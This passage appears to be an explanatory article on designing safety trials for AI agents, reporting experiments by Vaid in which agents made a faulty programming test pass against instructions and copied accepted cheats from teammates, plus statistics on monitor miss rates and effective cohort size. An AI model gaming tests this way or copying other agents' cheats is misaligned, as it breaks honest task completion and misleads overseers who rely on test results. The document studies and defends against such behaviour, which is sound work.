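Designers therefore need evidence of harm that doesn't depend on the agent's own account, such as records of which files it changed or complaints from people it dealt with. They also need to know how often their monitor misses harm, which they can measure by planting known incidents among ordinary transcripts and counting how many it finds. If it finds 80 of 100, an observed harm rate of 20 percent gives an estimated true rate of 25 percent, provided real incidents are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

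### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents can pick up bad habits from their teammates, whereas patients in a trial don't get side effects from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass.

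Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams that shared a record of each other's submissions, 94 percent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work.

In the opening round, when the record was still empty, 33 percent of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members who did not read it. Trial designers who treat the caution setting as the dose might not record a change to such a sentence, although it could have more effect than several dose increases.

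Catching a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the rejected work cheated too. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. A warning from an honest agent worked better if it came early. With one cheater in an unlabelled record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. In a separate experiment, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

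Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Part of that gap may exist because agents found the same problems tempting, so the experiments that changed only what an agent saw are stronger evidence of copying.

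The cheating did not carry over when the networks moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, it did carry over for agents who stayed in the same conversation. Among those who had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect.

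Whether an agent copies a cheat also depends on the model. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. This may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, so more serious misconduct may not spread at these rates.

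### How correlated agents shrink a cohort

When teammates copy each other, designers can work out the effective cohort, which is the number of independent agents that would give an equally precise estimate of the rate of harm. For n agents in teams of m, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here ρ is the correlation between two members of the same team. It is 0 if they behave independently and 1 if they always do the same thing.

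Suppose that one team in ten sees an accepted cheat early on, and that Vaid's rates then apply, with 94 percent cheating in those teams and 4 percent in the others. Overall, 13 percent of agents cheat. The correlation is the variation between teams divided by the total variation:

ρ = (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.90²) / (0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 0.645.

With 300 agents, the effective cohort depends heavily on how the designers group them:

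| Size of each team | Number of teams | Effective cohort |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 131 |
| 10 | 30 | 44 |
| 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 300 | 1 | 1.5 |

A test of 300 independent agents would estimate the 13 percent rate to within about 4 percentage points. If those agents worked in teams of ten, the margin would be about 10 points. For simplicity, the example assumes that one in ten teams is affected, whatever their size. But a larger team has more members who might cheat first, so the results for large teams are probably more complicated.

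Correlation also makes small cohorts look safer than they are. If three agents work separately and each has a 13 percent chance of cheating, all three stay honest 66 percent of the time. Three teammates in the example all stay honest about 80 percent of the time, because the cheating is concentrated in a few teams. Someone using the 3+3 on teammates would therefore move to the next level after the first cohort more often, although the average rate of cheating is the same.

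A test in which no agent cheats can't show whether cheating would spread from one agent to others. If 300 agents with no shared flaw all stay honest, the designers can conclude that fewer than about 1 percent cheat without being prompted by a teammate. But even at a rate of 1 percent, a network of 256 agents would have at least one spontaneous cheater 92 percent of the time, and that agent could start an outbreak.

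The number of agents that can see each other's work therefore needs its own series of steps, separate from the caution setting. In a sandbox, designers could plant a cheat in teams of four, then 16, then 256, counting each team as one subject. They could measure how far the cheat spreads at each size before letting teams of that size do real work. They could decide in advance to pause the whole team after a single accepted cheat, since the other members may already have read it.
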